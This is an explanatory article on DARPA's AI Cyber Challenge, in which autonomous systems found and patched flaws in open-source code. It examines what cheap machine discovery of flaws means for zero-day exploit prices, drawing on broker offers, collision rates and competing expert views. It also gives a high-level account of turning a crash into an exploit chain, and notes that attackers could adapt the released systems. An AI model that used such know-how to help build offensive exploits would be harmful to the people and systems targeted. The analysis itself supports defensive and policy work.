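# What DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge implies for the price of zero-day exploits

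## What the competition tested and what exploit buyers pay for

A zero-day vulnerability is a security flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, for example to run commands on someone else's phone. Governments want exploits for espionage and police work, and many of them buy from brokers, companies that buy exploits from researchers and resell them. In 2026 the broker Crowdfense was offering up to $7 million for an exploit that could break into an iPhone, according to the news site ForkLog.

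In August 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced the results of its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest between autonomous programs that find and fix flaws in open-source software. DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per competition task. This low cost raises the question of why anyone would pay millions of dollars for an exploit if a program can find a flaw for a few hundred.

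The $152 and the $7 million buy different things. DARPA compared its $152 with bug bounties, the rewards that software makers pay for privately reported flaws, not with exploit prices. How much the competition tells us about exploit prices depends on what the programs submitted and what a buyer expects for $7 million.

### The final

DARPA ran AIxCC from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Entrants built cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, prove and patch flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study whose authors include competitors and organizers, gives the fullest account of the contest. A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven. The scored round of the final opened in June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours, during which the teams could not touch their systems. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing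 and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models.

The scored tasks came from 24 open-source projects written in C or Java, including the network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million lines of code, and a photo-metadata library with 16,000. The organizers planted synthetic vulnerabilities in copies of this software. Most were modelled on N-days, which are flaws that have already been disclosed or patched but still work against systems that nobody has updated. Writing new variants kept the language models from reproducing memorized answers. Competing systems also earned points for real zero-days in the same code if they could trigger them.

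### One task from start to finish

For each task, the competition's server sent every system source code, tools for building and running it, a deadline, and usually one or more fuzzing harnesses. Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A harness is a small program that feeds those inputs to one part of a larger program, such as the part that reads PDF files. In a "full scan", the system had twelve hours to search the whole codebase. In a "delta scan", it had six hours to examine a recent change to the code, and only flaws that the change had introduced or exposed counted.

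The teams differed in how much of the search they gave to language models. BugBuster, the system built by a university-led team called 42-b3yond-6ug, relied on conventional fuzzing. *Two-year Recap*, a memoir by lkmidas, one of its builders, describes how it worked. Several fuzzers started at once while a language model read the code and wrote Python scripts to generate starting inputs that would reach more of the program. When an input caused a crash, another component reran it to weed out false alarms and grouped crashes that seemed to share a cause. A language-model agent then tried to write a fix for each group. Other teams relied more on the models, asking them to pick out suspicious code and write the crashing input directly.

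To score for a discovery, a system had to submit a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that shows a flaw is real by making the program crash or misbehave. The organizers reran each input and rejected it if the crash did not recur reliably. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as anything that enables a "harness-reachable crash". An exploit buyer would find this definition generous. lkmidas notes that even an input that made the program hang or run out of memory counted. A maintainer has good reason to fix such a bug, but making a program hang does not by itself give an intruder control of anything.

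The system could then submit a patch, a change to the source code that removes the flaw and leaves the software working. The organizers applied the patch, rebuilt the program and ran functional tests. They also tested it against every crashing input that any team had found for the same flaw, so a fix that stopped only one route to the crash would fail. Trail of Bits, a security company that entered the contest, says in *AIxCC finals* that its system looked for crashing inputs that might break rivals' patches.

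### How the scoring worked

A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Both lost value with time, according to a multiplier that fell in a straight line from 1 at the start of the task to 0.5 at the deadline:

multiplier = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

A system could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether an automated warning about the code was correct, and a bonus for identifying which proof, patch and warning belonged to the same flaw. If it matched them incorrectly, it lost points instead of earning the bonus.

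Suppose a system proves a flaw three hours into a twelve-hour task and patches it three hours later. The proof earns 2 × 0.875, or 1.75 points, and the patch earns 6 × 0.75, or 4.5. Correctly pairing the two adds half their sum, for a total of about 9.4. The organizers then multiplied the whole task's score by an accuracy factor, 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. This penalized occasional mistakes only slightly but guessing heavily. A system with half its submissions wrong lost about 6 percent of its score, while one with three quarters wrong lost almost a third.

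The scoring weights reflected the contest's purpose. Andrew Carney, who managed the programme, said in a podcast episode, DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), that there were already many efforts to automate the discovery of vulnerabilities and that "patching is where we really change the game". The contest awarded no points for exploits. Zhang and colleagues recall that systems in DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, did write exploits against one another, though the targets were custom-made programs running on a special operating system.

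### From a defect to exclusive access

Suppose a library that phones use to display photographs has a flaw. When it opens certain malformed files, it copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. At this stage the flaw is only a defect, and perhaps nobody knows about it.

A fuzzer or a language model then produces a photo file that makes the library crash every time. This file is the proof of vulnerability, and AIxCC required no further step towards an attack. The next step in the contest was to patch the flaw, and AIxCC rewarded patches most. Once the maker ships a patch and users install it, any exploit for the same flaw loses its value.

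Someone who wants to sell the flaw has to do more than cause a crash. The crash shows that the file can overwrite memory, but a working exploit must write chosen values to a chosen place so that the phone runs the attacker's instructions. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an essay on the economics of exploits, calls the intermediate product a "primitive", meaning a tested way of turning a defect into one useful capability. Ellis writes that most defects never become weapons. Brokers buy primitives as components, though the prices rarely become public.

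The work needed to turn a crash into an exploit varies a lot. Some of the Java flaws in AIxCC were command injections, in which a program passes outside text to the operating system as a command. Proof of such a flaw is already close to an attack. A memory error in C may take weeks of further work to exploit, and that work may fail.

Even a working exploit for the photo library would probably disappoint a buyer. Modern phones confine the code that handles incoming files, so an intruder who controls it can reach little else. The seller needs another exploit to break out of the confinement and more to take over the core of the operating system. A series of exploits used this way is called an exploit chain. According to SecurityWeek, these defences are why Operation Zero, a Russian broker, asks for chains rather than single flaws. Ellis estimates that a modern chain needs five or more components,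 while three were enough five years ago. Each extra component also makes the chain less reliable. If five components each work 90 percent of the time, independently, the chain works only 59 percent of the time, and a failed attempt may alert the target.

The last stage, and the customer's goal, is continuing access to someone's messages or location through a route that nobody else knows. Any software update can break a link in the chain, so the supplier has to keep testing and repairing it for as long as the contract lasts. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million chain that costs $200,000 a month to maintain. At that rate, total maintenance spending exceeds the purchase price in just under three years.

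AIxCC therefore tested the stages from defect to reproducible crash in open-source code. Competitors were given the build tools and, in every scored task, a harness. The competition did not test how cheaply a machine can turn a crash into an exploit, join exploits into a chain or keep the chain working. The $152 covers none of that work, but it does cover writing patches, which exploit sellers don't need.

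### What sets a price

The target has the most visible effect on price. Crowdfense's top offer was $5 million for Android when it was $7 million for iOS. Brokers pay most for "zero-click" chains, which need no action from the victim. In 2024, Crowdfense offered up to $9 million for a zero-click chain that could be delivered by text message, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Reliability also affects the price, for the reasons already given.

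Secrecy is harder to price because the buyer cannot check it. d'Antoine (2026), who heads the offensive-security firm Margin Research, writes in *Introducing the Half-Day* that an exploit has been valuable because people assume only the supplier and the customer know about it. The customer generally cannot inspect an exploit before paying, because that would reveal the secret. The longer an exploit waits for a buyer, the more likely it is to lose its value.

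That makes an exploit's expected life part of its price. That life can end because the maker happens to rewrite the code, because a victim detects the exploit, or because of a collision, when someone else independently finds the same flaw. Ellis cites a 2017 RAND study that put the typical life of a privately held flaw at about 6.9 years and the chance of a collision at 5.7 percent a year. He thinks 6.9 years is almost certainly too long for 2026. d'Antoine coined the term "half-day" for a flaw that is technically still a zero-day but is in software that AI systems search so heavily that buyers must assume it will have a short life.

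### Bounties, offers and sales

Published zero-day prices mix different kinds of payment. In a bug bounty, the software's maker pays for a report so it can fix the flaw, which ends the secrecy that a broker's customer would be paying for. The researcher usually doesn't have to maintain the exploit afterwards. Google's record bounty as of 2022 was $605,000 for a chain of five Android bugs, ForkLog reports, roughly an eighth of what Crowdfense now advertises for Android. The gap is narrower for the largest bounties. Apple raised its bounty for a full chain to $2 million in 2025, according to Ellis, and *AI批量轰炸苹果bug赏金计划，审核团队已下线* (程, 2026) gives $5 million as the reward for the most serious and complex finds.

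Bounties also depend on how many reports a company can read. Apple limited bug bounty submissions in August 2026 because it was receiving too many AI-generated reports (Washenko, 2026, *Apple caps bug bounty program due to deluge of AI submissions*). Google had paused its open-source bug bounty programme for the same reason by early October (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). A company's decision to stop paying for reports is therefore not evidence that exploits have become cheap.

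A broker's advertised maximum is an offer for the best product the broker can imagine, and it may never have been paid. Crowdfense's $7 million offer for iOS is a useful reference point if read that way. It is about 46,000 times DARPA's cost per task, but it is for a finished, secret exploit chain against one of the best-defended consumer products. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a catalogue that ranks price evidence by quality, places such lists well below invoices and government disclosures and marks them "OFFER ONLY". Advertised prices can be too low or too high. Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, has suggested that rival brokers pay more than their outdated lists show, although as a competitor he is hardly a neutral witness. Ellis, by contrast, compares an advertised ceiling of $20 million with an average of about $162,000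 per exploit in one documented case. The ceiling applied to complete smartphone chains, though, and the average may include much less valuable exploits.

Records of actual sales are scarce. The catalogue lists $900,000 for the security firm Azimuth's work on the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, and a €960,000 invoice from the Italian surveillance company Hacking Team to Sudan. Sellers may also wait months for the full price. Ellis describes the terms that Maor Shwartz, founder of the brokerage Q-recon, made public in 2019. The buyer paid nothing in advance, a share after the exploit passed about two weeks of testing, and the rest over three to six months. The broker's commission was 15 to 17 percent.

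## What the final found, patched and cost

The evidence on the cost of finding flaws by machine is much better than the evidence on exploit prices, because DARPA recorded each system's submissions and spending in the final.

### Who won, and why

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits came second with 219.4 points and won $3 million. Theori, a team of AI and security specialists in the United States and South Korea, came third with 210.7 points and won $1.5 million. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced the placings.

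Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, ran many bug-finding methods in parallel, let them share promising inputs, and used eight differently designed agents to write patches. Trail of Bits' Buttercup split the work into fixed steps and used mid-priced language models only where conventional tools were inadequate. Theori's RoboDuck gave the models more control. Its agents sifted thousands of suspected bugs and tried to write a crashing input for each plausible one.

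The final rankings don't reliably show which design finds flaws best. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability. Atlantis kept scoring through all seven phases of the final, while Buttercup's score levelled off after the third phase and RoboDuck's after the fourth. Wireshark probably triggered these plateaus, as its compiled harnesses took up about a terabyte of disk space.

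Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits on accuracy. It was ahead before the accuracy factor, which cut its score by 16.3 points and left it 8.7 points behind. According to Trail of Bits, Theori allowed itself to submit up to two patches without proof of a flaw for every patch with proof. Most of its wrong submissions came in bursts on a few challenges.

The table below shows what each team achieved and spent. The counts of flaws and patches are calculated from the submission totals and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues published.

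| Team | Score | Flaws proved | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Model spending | Cloud spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 6 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 5 | $21,100 | $18,500 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 43 | $11,500 | $20,300 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 46 | $12,200 | $63,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 0 | $2,900 | $54,900 |
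| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 1 | $1,100 | $38,700 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | $600 | $7,100 |

42-b3yond-6ug finished sixth because a bug in its submission code lost it most of its patch points. Yet its fuzzing-based system proved 41 flaws, almost as many as the winner's, and the team spent only about $1,100 on language models.

### The planted flaws

Together the systems found 54 of the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Early reports such as CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* gave a discovery rate of 77 percent because DARPA first said that the organizers had planted 70 vulnerabilities. By that count, which DARPA later corrected, the systems had patched 61 percent.

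These rates depend partly on how hard the flaws were to find. After the contest, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary parallel fuzzing, with no language model, on the harnesses that could reach planted flaws. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours and pooled the results of three runs. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats. The whole test used 8,906 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $450 at an assumed five cents an hour. The comparison somewhat favors fuzzing, since the researchers already knew which harnesses to run.

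The teams found 22 flaws that this test missed, probably mostly because of language models. A model can work out from the source code what format an input needs and then write a file with the right compression or encoding, which random changes to a file almost never produce. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where the system knew which recent change to examine, so the models helped most when the search was already narrow. Someone looking for a way into a whole phone operating system isn't told which change to examine, although anyone can watch public changes to open-source code.

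Both the teams and the fuzzing test missed seven flaws, two of them in curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, called the flaws planted in his project "rather straight forward" in *AIxCC curl details*. Three of the planted flaws were null-pointer errors, which crash a program when it tries to use a memory address that it never set. The organizers had put them in made-up network protocols. Every system failed to trigger two of the three, because the input had to survive encryption or similar scrambling before it reached the faulty line. A flaw that is easy to notice in the code can still be hard to prove, let alone exploit.

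### The real flaws

Exploit buyers want zero-days, so the real flaws matter more to them than the planted ones. Published counts of the real flaws differ. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, six in C and twelve in Java. Zhang and colleagues list 25 in ten projects, and the systems patched 12 of those flaws. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste gives 27 and writes that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced them all. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which coordinated the reports to maintainers.

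The totals probably differ because people counted at different times and by different rules. DARPA announced its 18 while checks were still under way, and deciding whether two crashes come from one flaw or two takes some judgement. The 27 may not include all of the 25, because Woeste's list of affected projects leaves out PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, where Zhang and colleagues count nine flaws.

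The 25 flaws break down by type of crash as follows.

| Type of crash | Flaws | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Call stack exhausted | 8 | PDFBox (6), POI, healthcare-data-harmonization |
| Memory exhausted or leaked | 7 | POI (3), PDFBox (2), HertzBeat, Mongoose |
| Signed integer overflow | 4 | shadowsocks-libev (3), Little CMS |
| Buffer overflow | 2 | curl, Wireshark |
| Program aborted | 2 | curl, systemd |
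| Segmentation fault | 1 | curl |
| Missing Java class | 1 | PDFBox |

A program exhausts its call stack when it makes so many nested calls that it runs out of the memory reserved for tracking them. In Java this raises an error and overwrites nothing. Call stack exhaustion and running out of memory, which together make up 15 of the 25, may let an attacker stop a service but normally not take it over. An integer overflow occurs when the result of a calculation is too large for the space set aside for it. Only the two buffer overflows clearly involved access beyond the end of a block of memory. The segmentation fault, which occurs when a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to, may have had a similar cause.

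The type of crash doesn't show whether a flaw is exploitable. The testing tools use "buffer overflow" for both reading and writing past the end of a buffer, and reading a few extra bytes may be useless to an attacker. An integer overflow, which sounds less serious, can make a program reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it. Someone would have to try to build an exploit to find out whether a flaw is exploitable.

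Brokers advertise their highest prices for exploits of phone operating systems and browsers, and none of the ten projects is either one. A flaw in curl could still interest a buyer, because many products include curl. But the seller would have to show that a valuable product passes an attacker's data to the faulty code.

Some maintainers did not regard the findings as security flaws. The maintainers of Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, tell users in its documentation to "Expect any type of Exception when processing documents". Woeste explains that under this policy, an exception alone is not a vulnerability.

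Several of the real flaws also had more than one finder. The maintainers of systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, found and fixed one in parallel with the contest. OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, had already found another. Woeste reports that projects fixed others before anyone told them, probably because the teams had sent them harnesses that found the same bugs. Anyone hoping to sell a secret exploit for one of these flaws would have been relying on a bug that someone else had also found.

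The systems also often found the same flaws as one another. The seven teams made 203 correct proofs, not counting repeats by the same team, and these covered about 79 distinct flaws (54 planted and 25 real). On average, between two and three teams proved each flaw. They were searching the same code at the same time with the same harnesses, so overlap should be much less likely in ordinary conditions. Still, if one such system can find a flaw cheaply, another often can too.

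### Where the $152 comes from

The seven teams spent a total of $359,000 on 53 codebases, or about $970 per team for each codebase. DARPA's announcement gives the $152 as a cost "per competition task", which could be mistaken for the cost of searching one codebase. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* reported it as the average cost of finding and patching a vulnerability. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) came closer, calling it the cost per "successfully completed" task.

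Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* give the clearest definition of the $152, which is the average cost of one "task success". A proof of vulnerability, a patch, a judgement on an automated warning and a correct grouping of these each count as one success. A system that proved a flaw, patched it and paired the two therefore had three successes, which would cost about $456 at DARPA's average.

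DARPA does not explain in the announcement or on the slides how it derived the $152 figure, so any reconstruction is inference. At $152 each, the $359,000 would have paid for about 2,360 successes, but the teams had far fewer distinct ones. The data from Zhang and colleagues imply about 430, made up of 203 proofs, 99 patches, 91 groupings and just under 40 judgements. The scores allow a wider range of about 390 to 690, because the points for each submission depended on its speed.

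DARPA may have calculated its $152 average from only the $82,000 that the teams spent on language models. That would imply about 540 successes, which fits the scores, although the direct count of 430 would put the average closer to $190. Alternatively, DARPA may have divided total spending by all accepted submissions, including repeats. The teams made about 2,950 submissions, more than 1,200 of them from Lacrosse, whose failing system repeatedly submitted proofs of a single flaw. If about four-fifths of all submissions counted as successes, the average comes to $152.

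Neither explanation fits exactly. If the first is right, the $152 excludes cloud computing, which was more than three-quarters of total spending. If the second is right, one malfunctioning system made the average look much lower. Total spending per distinct success was about $830.

### What a flaw cost

The cost per flaw is easier to compare with an exploit price. Total spending comes to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws found, or about $14,400 for each of the 25 real ones. Neither is a true unit cost, because the total covers finding both kinds of flaw, writing patches, and having seven teams search the same code.

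A more informative measure is each team's own spending per flaw it proved, which was about $940 for Theori, $970 for 42-b3yond-6ug, $1,400 for Trail of Bits and $2,400 for Team Atlanta. These figures still include patching and mix planted flaws with real ones. They are also averages over many easy flaws, so they are a poor guide to the cost of finding a harder one.

An exploit developer would want only a few of these flaws. If the two real buffer overflows were the only useful finds, each cost about $180,000. That overstates their cost, since the money also paid for everything else, but it gives some idea of how quickly the cost per flaw rises when a buyer is selective.

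These calculations leave out the cost of building the systems. Each finalist received $2 million to refine its system in the year before the final, according to Trail of Bits (2025). For seven teams that is $14 million, about 39 times what they spent in the scored round. The top three then shared $8.5 million in prizes. Development is a one-off expense, so its share of the cost per flaw shrinks as people keep using the systems.

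The 301 supplied harnesses also saved the teams a good deal of preparation. Someone searching unfamiliar software may have to write the harnesses first, which means working out where outside data enters the program and how to feed it in. For closed software, such as much of a phone's operating system, there may be no source code to work from.

Human checking adds to the cost. Confirming the real flaws took Ada Logics several rounds of testing. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a proof of each of the 63 planted flaws and asked it for patches. It correctly patched 33 for about $120 in model charges. But 38 percent of the patches that passed the automatic tests were wrong, and checking the patches by hand took a person-week, which at a professional salary would cost far more than the model. An exploit seller would instead have to check which crashes are worth pursuing.

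### The release of the systems

Anyone starting now can avoid most of the development cost because all seven systems are open source, which DARPA made a condition of payment. Four teams, including the top three, released their code on the day of the awards, and DARPA confirmed in September 2025 that the other three had released theirs. In his slides, Carney also announced the release of SHERPA, a tool that generates harnesses automatically and could reduce the cost of preparation.

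Trail of Bits published a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop. The systems that competed in the final are harder to adopt because the teams built them for large cloud clusters. The licences allow exploit developers to use the code on the same terms as maintainers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt the designs to write exploits automatically.

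## Three views of what cheap discovery does to exploit prices

Anyone can now download the systems that competed in AIxCC. Cheaper discovery helps people who fix flaws as well as people who sell exploits for them, so its effect on prices isn't obvious. The DARPA officials who ran the contest expect defenders to gain most. d'Antoine expects flaws to stay secret for less time. Ondrej Vlcek of AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability discovery, expects common flaws to become worthless and rare ones to become more expensive. Only the DARPA officials were speaking about AIxCC, and they did not discuss exploit prices.

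### A simple price model

A seller won't keep making exploits for less than they cost to make, counting the attempts that fail. Production cost is therefore the seller's floor. The most a buyer will pay is roughly:

ceiling = value of access per year × expected life in years

The price falls between the floor and the ceiling, and is closer to the floor when more sellers offer something comparable. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) likewise separates production cost from price, which it says also depends on scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk and the substitutes available to the buyer. AIxCC's $152 per task covers one part of the floor, and the contest had no way to measure the ceiling.

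The 6.9-year average life and 5.7 percent collision rate that Ellis cites come from a study by RAND, a US research organization. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) describes 207 exploits from a private research group, covering 2002 to 2016. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The study estimated collisions by checking at regular intervals how many of the group's secret flaws other people had found and disclosed. The median rate was 5.7 percent for one-year intervals and 0.87 percent for 90-day intervals, and the rate over the full 14 years was 40 percent.

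These figures come from one group's collection, and Ablon warns against applying them to collections that differ from it. They also count only public disclosures. If a rival spy agency found the same flaw and kept quiet, the study would still count the flaw as secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of governments that hoard flaws worry most about secret rediscovery.

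Suppose, as a hypothetical, that access to a certain phone is worth $1 million a year to a buyer. The buyer would pay at most $7 million for an exploit expected to last seven years, roughly RAND's average, and $1 million for one expected to last a year. (The $7 million figure matches Crowdfense's iPhone offer by coincidence.) If the buyer discounts future benefits by 10 percent a year, those limits fall to about $4 million and $900,000, so the drop from the longer-lived exploit to the shorter-lived one is smaller but still large.

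Now suppose the exploit costs $2 million to make. With a seven-year life, buyer and seller have $5 million to bargain over. With a one-year life, they have no deal unless cheaper discovery and development bring the cost below $1 million, so a shorter life can prevent a sale rather than lower the price.

### Patching and the supply of flaws

DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said in the agency's announcement that the contest's technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge". Kathleen Fisher, who directed DARPA's information technology office, told the agency's podcast that AIxCC pointed towards software that "does what it's supposed to do and nothing else". Both were presenting their own agency's results and wanted software maintainers to adopt the tools, so they had an incentive to sound optimistic.

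Their argument depends on patching. According to AIChief's account of Grauer's *Attack of the killer script kiddies* (2026), Dan Guido of Trail of Bits said that when AIxCC began, 10 to 20 systems could already find far more bugs than people could patch. Another system that only finds bugs would mostly add to that backlog, while one that also writes fixes can reduce it. Carney told OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that since the final, some teams had suggested patches to maintainers that were nearly identical to the ones adopted.

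The officials did not say what this would mean for exploit sellers. If DARPA's programme succeeds, the remaining exploits could become more expensive, because each patch removes a flaw that someone might have sold. As the supply shrinks, sellers have to search longer, which raises the floor. Buyers also have fewer alternatives, which moves the price towards the ceiling and may raise the ceiling too.

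Firefox provides the strongest evidence for depletion. In April 2026 Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that one release of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all", The Next Web reports. But Mozilla wants people to think its browser is safe, and a finite number can still be very large. Programmers also keep adding new code with new flaws. Ablon notes that the long lives and few collisions of flaws may mean there are so many that fixing one gives only modest protection. If that is true of a given product, sellers might still find plenty of flaws after hundreds of patches.

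A patch also has to reach users. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, but only "assuming the defenders can patch, and push those patches out to users quickly". CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that large organizations typically take 30 to 60 days to patch. It cites AIxCC among its evidence.

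A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out which flaw the maker fixed, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. CERT-EU expects AI to speed up this work. A buyer whose target updates slowly may then settle for an inexpensive exploit for the patched flaw (an N-day), so for some weeks a patch can reduce what that buyer would pay for a zero-day.

DARPA anticipated the problem of adoption. Winchell said each finalist could earn up to $200,000 more, in steps of $10,000, by getting its system into use on critical infrastructure software.

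### Attackers' access to the contest systems

Attackers may struggle to use the released systems. In March 2026, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) described all seven as "largely unusable". According to Georgia Tech, Andrew Chin of Team Atlanta blamed incompatible infrastructure and a lack of long-term maintenance. Chin was introducing a project to fix these problems, which gave him a reason to stress the difficulty. The obstacles also affect defenders, and a well-funded exploit developer can probably overcome them more easily than a volunteer maintainer can. If the project succeeds, the systems will become easier for both to use.

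Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) says the laptop version was tuned to an AI budget suited to individual projects. Michael Brown, who spoke for the team on DARPA's podcast, said "virtually anybody can use the code". He was inviting defenders to use it, but attackers can use it too. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, spoke of developers using such agents to fix flaws "ahead of attackers". He also told reporters that combining the teams' systems would produce something "ridiculously high performing", according to The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025). An exploit developer could try the same combination.

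By spring 2026 some competitors sounded more worried. Guido warned that AI could "supercharge" unskilled attackers, and Tim Becker of Theori said that finding serious flaws now took hours instead of weeks or months, according to AI Directory. They were talking about AI tools in general. Both work for companies that sell security services and benefit from such warnings.

Withholding the contest code would probably not have delayed capable attackers for long. CERT-EU used publicly available models to build its own system for finding and exploiting flaws, and says the work took only expertise that any well-resourced adversary already has. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) cites Villager, an attack-testing tool from the Chinese company Cyberspike that uses a DeepSeek model to automate whole attacks. Such tools may lower an exploit seller's costs,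 but a government may also decide that it can use them to make its own exploits and stop buying.

### Exploits with a short life

d'Antoine argues that an exploit in heavily searched software, her "half-day", is worth as much as any other zero-day, but only for "a brief window of time". The supplier has to assume that rivals and the maker's own security team will soon find the same flaw. The customer may discover that a rival service already has it, or that it duplicates exploits the customer already owns. d'Antoine also asks whether finding a flaw with an AI tool that belongs to an adversary might ruin it from the start.

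She heads a company in the exploit business. She concludes that skilled researchers will become more important and that government customers should work more closely with industry, which would suit her firm. But she also says that the days of "exquisite, hand-crafted exploits" are over or nearly over, which doesn't help sell traditional exploits.

Linux maintainers now see collisions routinely. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, wrote that the kernel's security list used to receive two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day, most of them correct (quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). Every day, he added, two people report the same bug, "something that never happened before". Greg Kroah-Hartman, another maintainer, reported that different groups were finding the same flaw in the few days it takes to merge a fix (greg k-h, 2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux,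 concluded that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware.

A more dramatic case came in October 2026 and involved PHP, the programming language used by most websites. Dan Lorenc's team heard on a Friday that someone had found a problem in PHP. That night the team found the same flaw, which was 14 years old, by giving a frontier model a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities, according to a post by Lorenc quoted in *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The team had a valuable hint, though, because it already knew that PHP had a flaw to find.

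None of this gives a new collision rate to compare with RAND's 5.7 percent. Duplicate reports involve flaws that current tools find easily, and a broker's stock may contain harder ones. If the risk of losing an exploit is constant over time, cutting its average life from seven years to one would require the chance of losing it within a year to rise from 13 percent to 63 percent.

Buyers who lose exploits sooner may have to buy more of them. In 2017, Ablon was already advising attackers to keep a few flaws in reserve for each software package. Suppose a buyer wants to be 95 percent sure of still having a working exploit after a year. If exploits fail independently, the buyer needs to start with two when their average life is seven years, and seven when it is one year. But a single AI search by the software's maker could expose several at once, in which case a bigger reserve would give less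 protection than this calculation suggests.

Speed also matters more. More than 70 percent of the exploits in RAND's sample took a month or less to develop. That delay is minor for an exploit that lasts seven years, but it may use up most of the exploit's life if someone else will find the flaw within weeks. For this reason d'Antoine considers automation necessary for suppliers. She expects the market to swing between oversupply and undersupply, depending on the target and the AI models available at the time.

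A shorter exploit lifespan would matter little to some customers. A police force that needs one suspect's messages this week gets nearly the full benefit from an exploit that will fail next month, provided the force can buy and use it in time.

### Common and rare flaws

Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, also begins with collisions but concludes that buyers will pay more for the best exploits, the ones that widely shared AI models miss. If attackers, defenders and researchers all query the same few models, they will all find the same flaws. A flaw that a simple prompt can find is then worth almost nothing, because nobody can keep it exclusive.

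d'Antoine discounts anything in heavily searched software, whereas Vlcek looks at how hard the particular flaw is to find. An iPhone exploit that current models cannot reproduce would be a half-day to d'Antoine, since Apple's software attracts so much scrutiny. To Vlcek it would be a prize.

In Vlcek's account, a bug can be rare even if it is technically simple. Criminals used an ordinary type of bug in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to breach thousands of organizations. The bug was valuable because many organizations exposed the program to the internet and nobody else knew about the flaw. Automated discovery could therefore lower the price of some simple bugs, while others stay very expensive because they are in software that few people have searched.

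Vlcek has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because AISLE sells searches that it says find flaws other tools miss, and the essay ends by offering one. Vlcek's main evidence is the rise in brokers' advertised prices. Vlcek also says, without giving figures, that when AISLE compared different analysis systems on the same code, their findings barely overlapped. Findings overlapped more in the AIxCC final, where two or three of the seven teams proved each flaw on average, but all the teams used the same harnesses.

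A flaw that is hard to find may not stay that way. Xint, the commercial arm of Theori, tested seven generally available models on a critical flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the flaw was out of reach in May 2026. The best model had run for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it before one found it for $43 in July. Another attempt in September cost about $4. Someone who bought the flaw in May expecting it to stay secret for years would have overpaid.

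Xint sells security testing, and it already knew the flaw was there. Pesoli and colleagues warn that finding a known flaw again is much easier than searching a large program without guidance. They cite an Anthropic search in which the run that found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $50. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. So $4 isn't the cost of finding the next V8 flaw. But the drop since May suggests that hard flaws can become easier to find within months.

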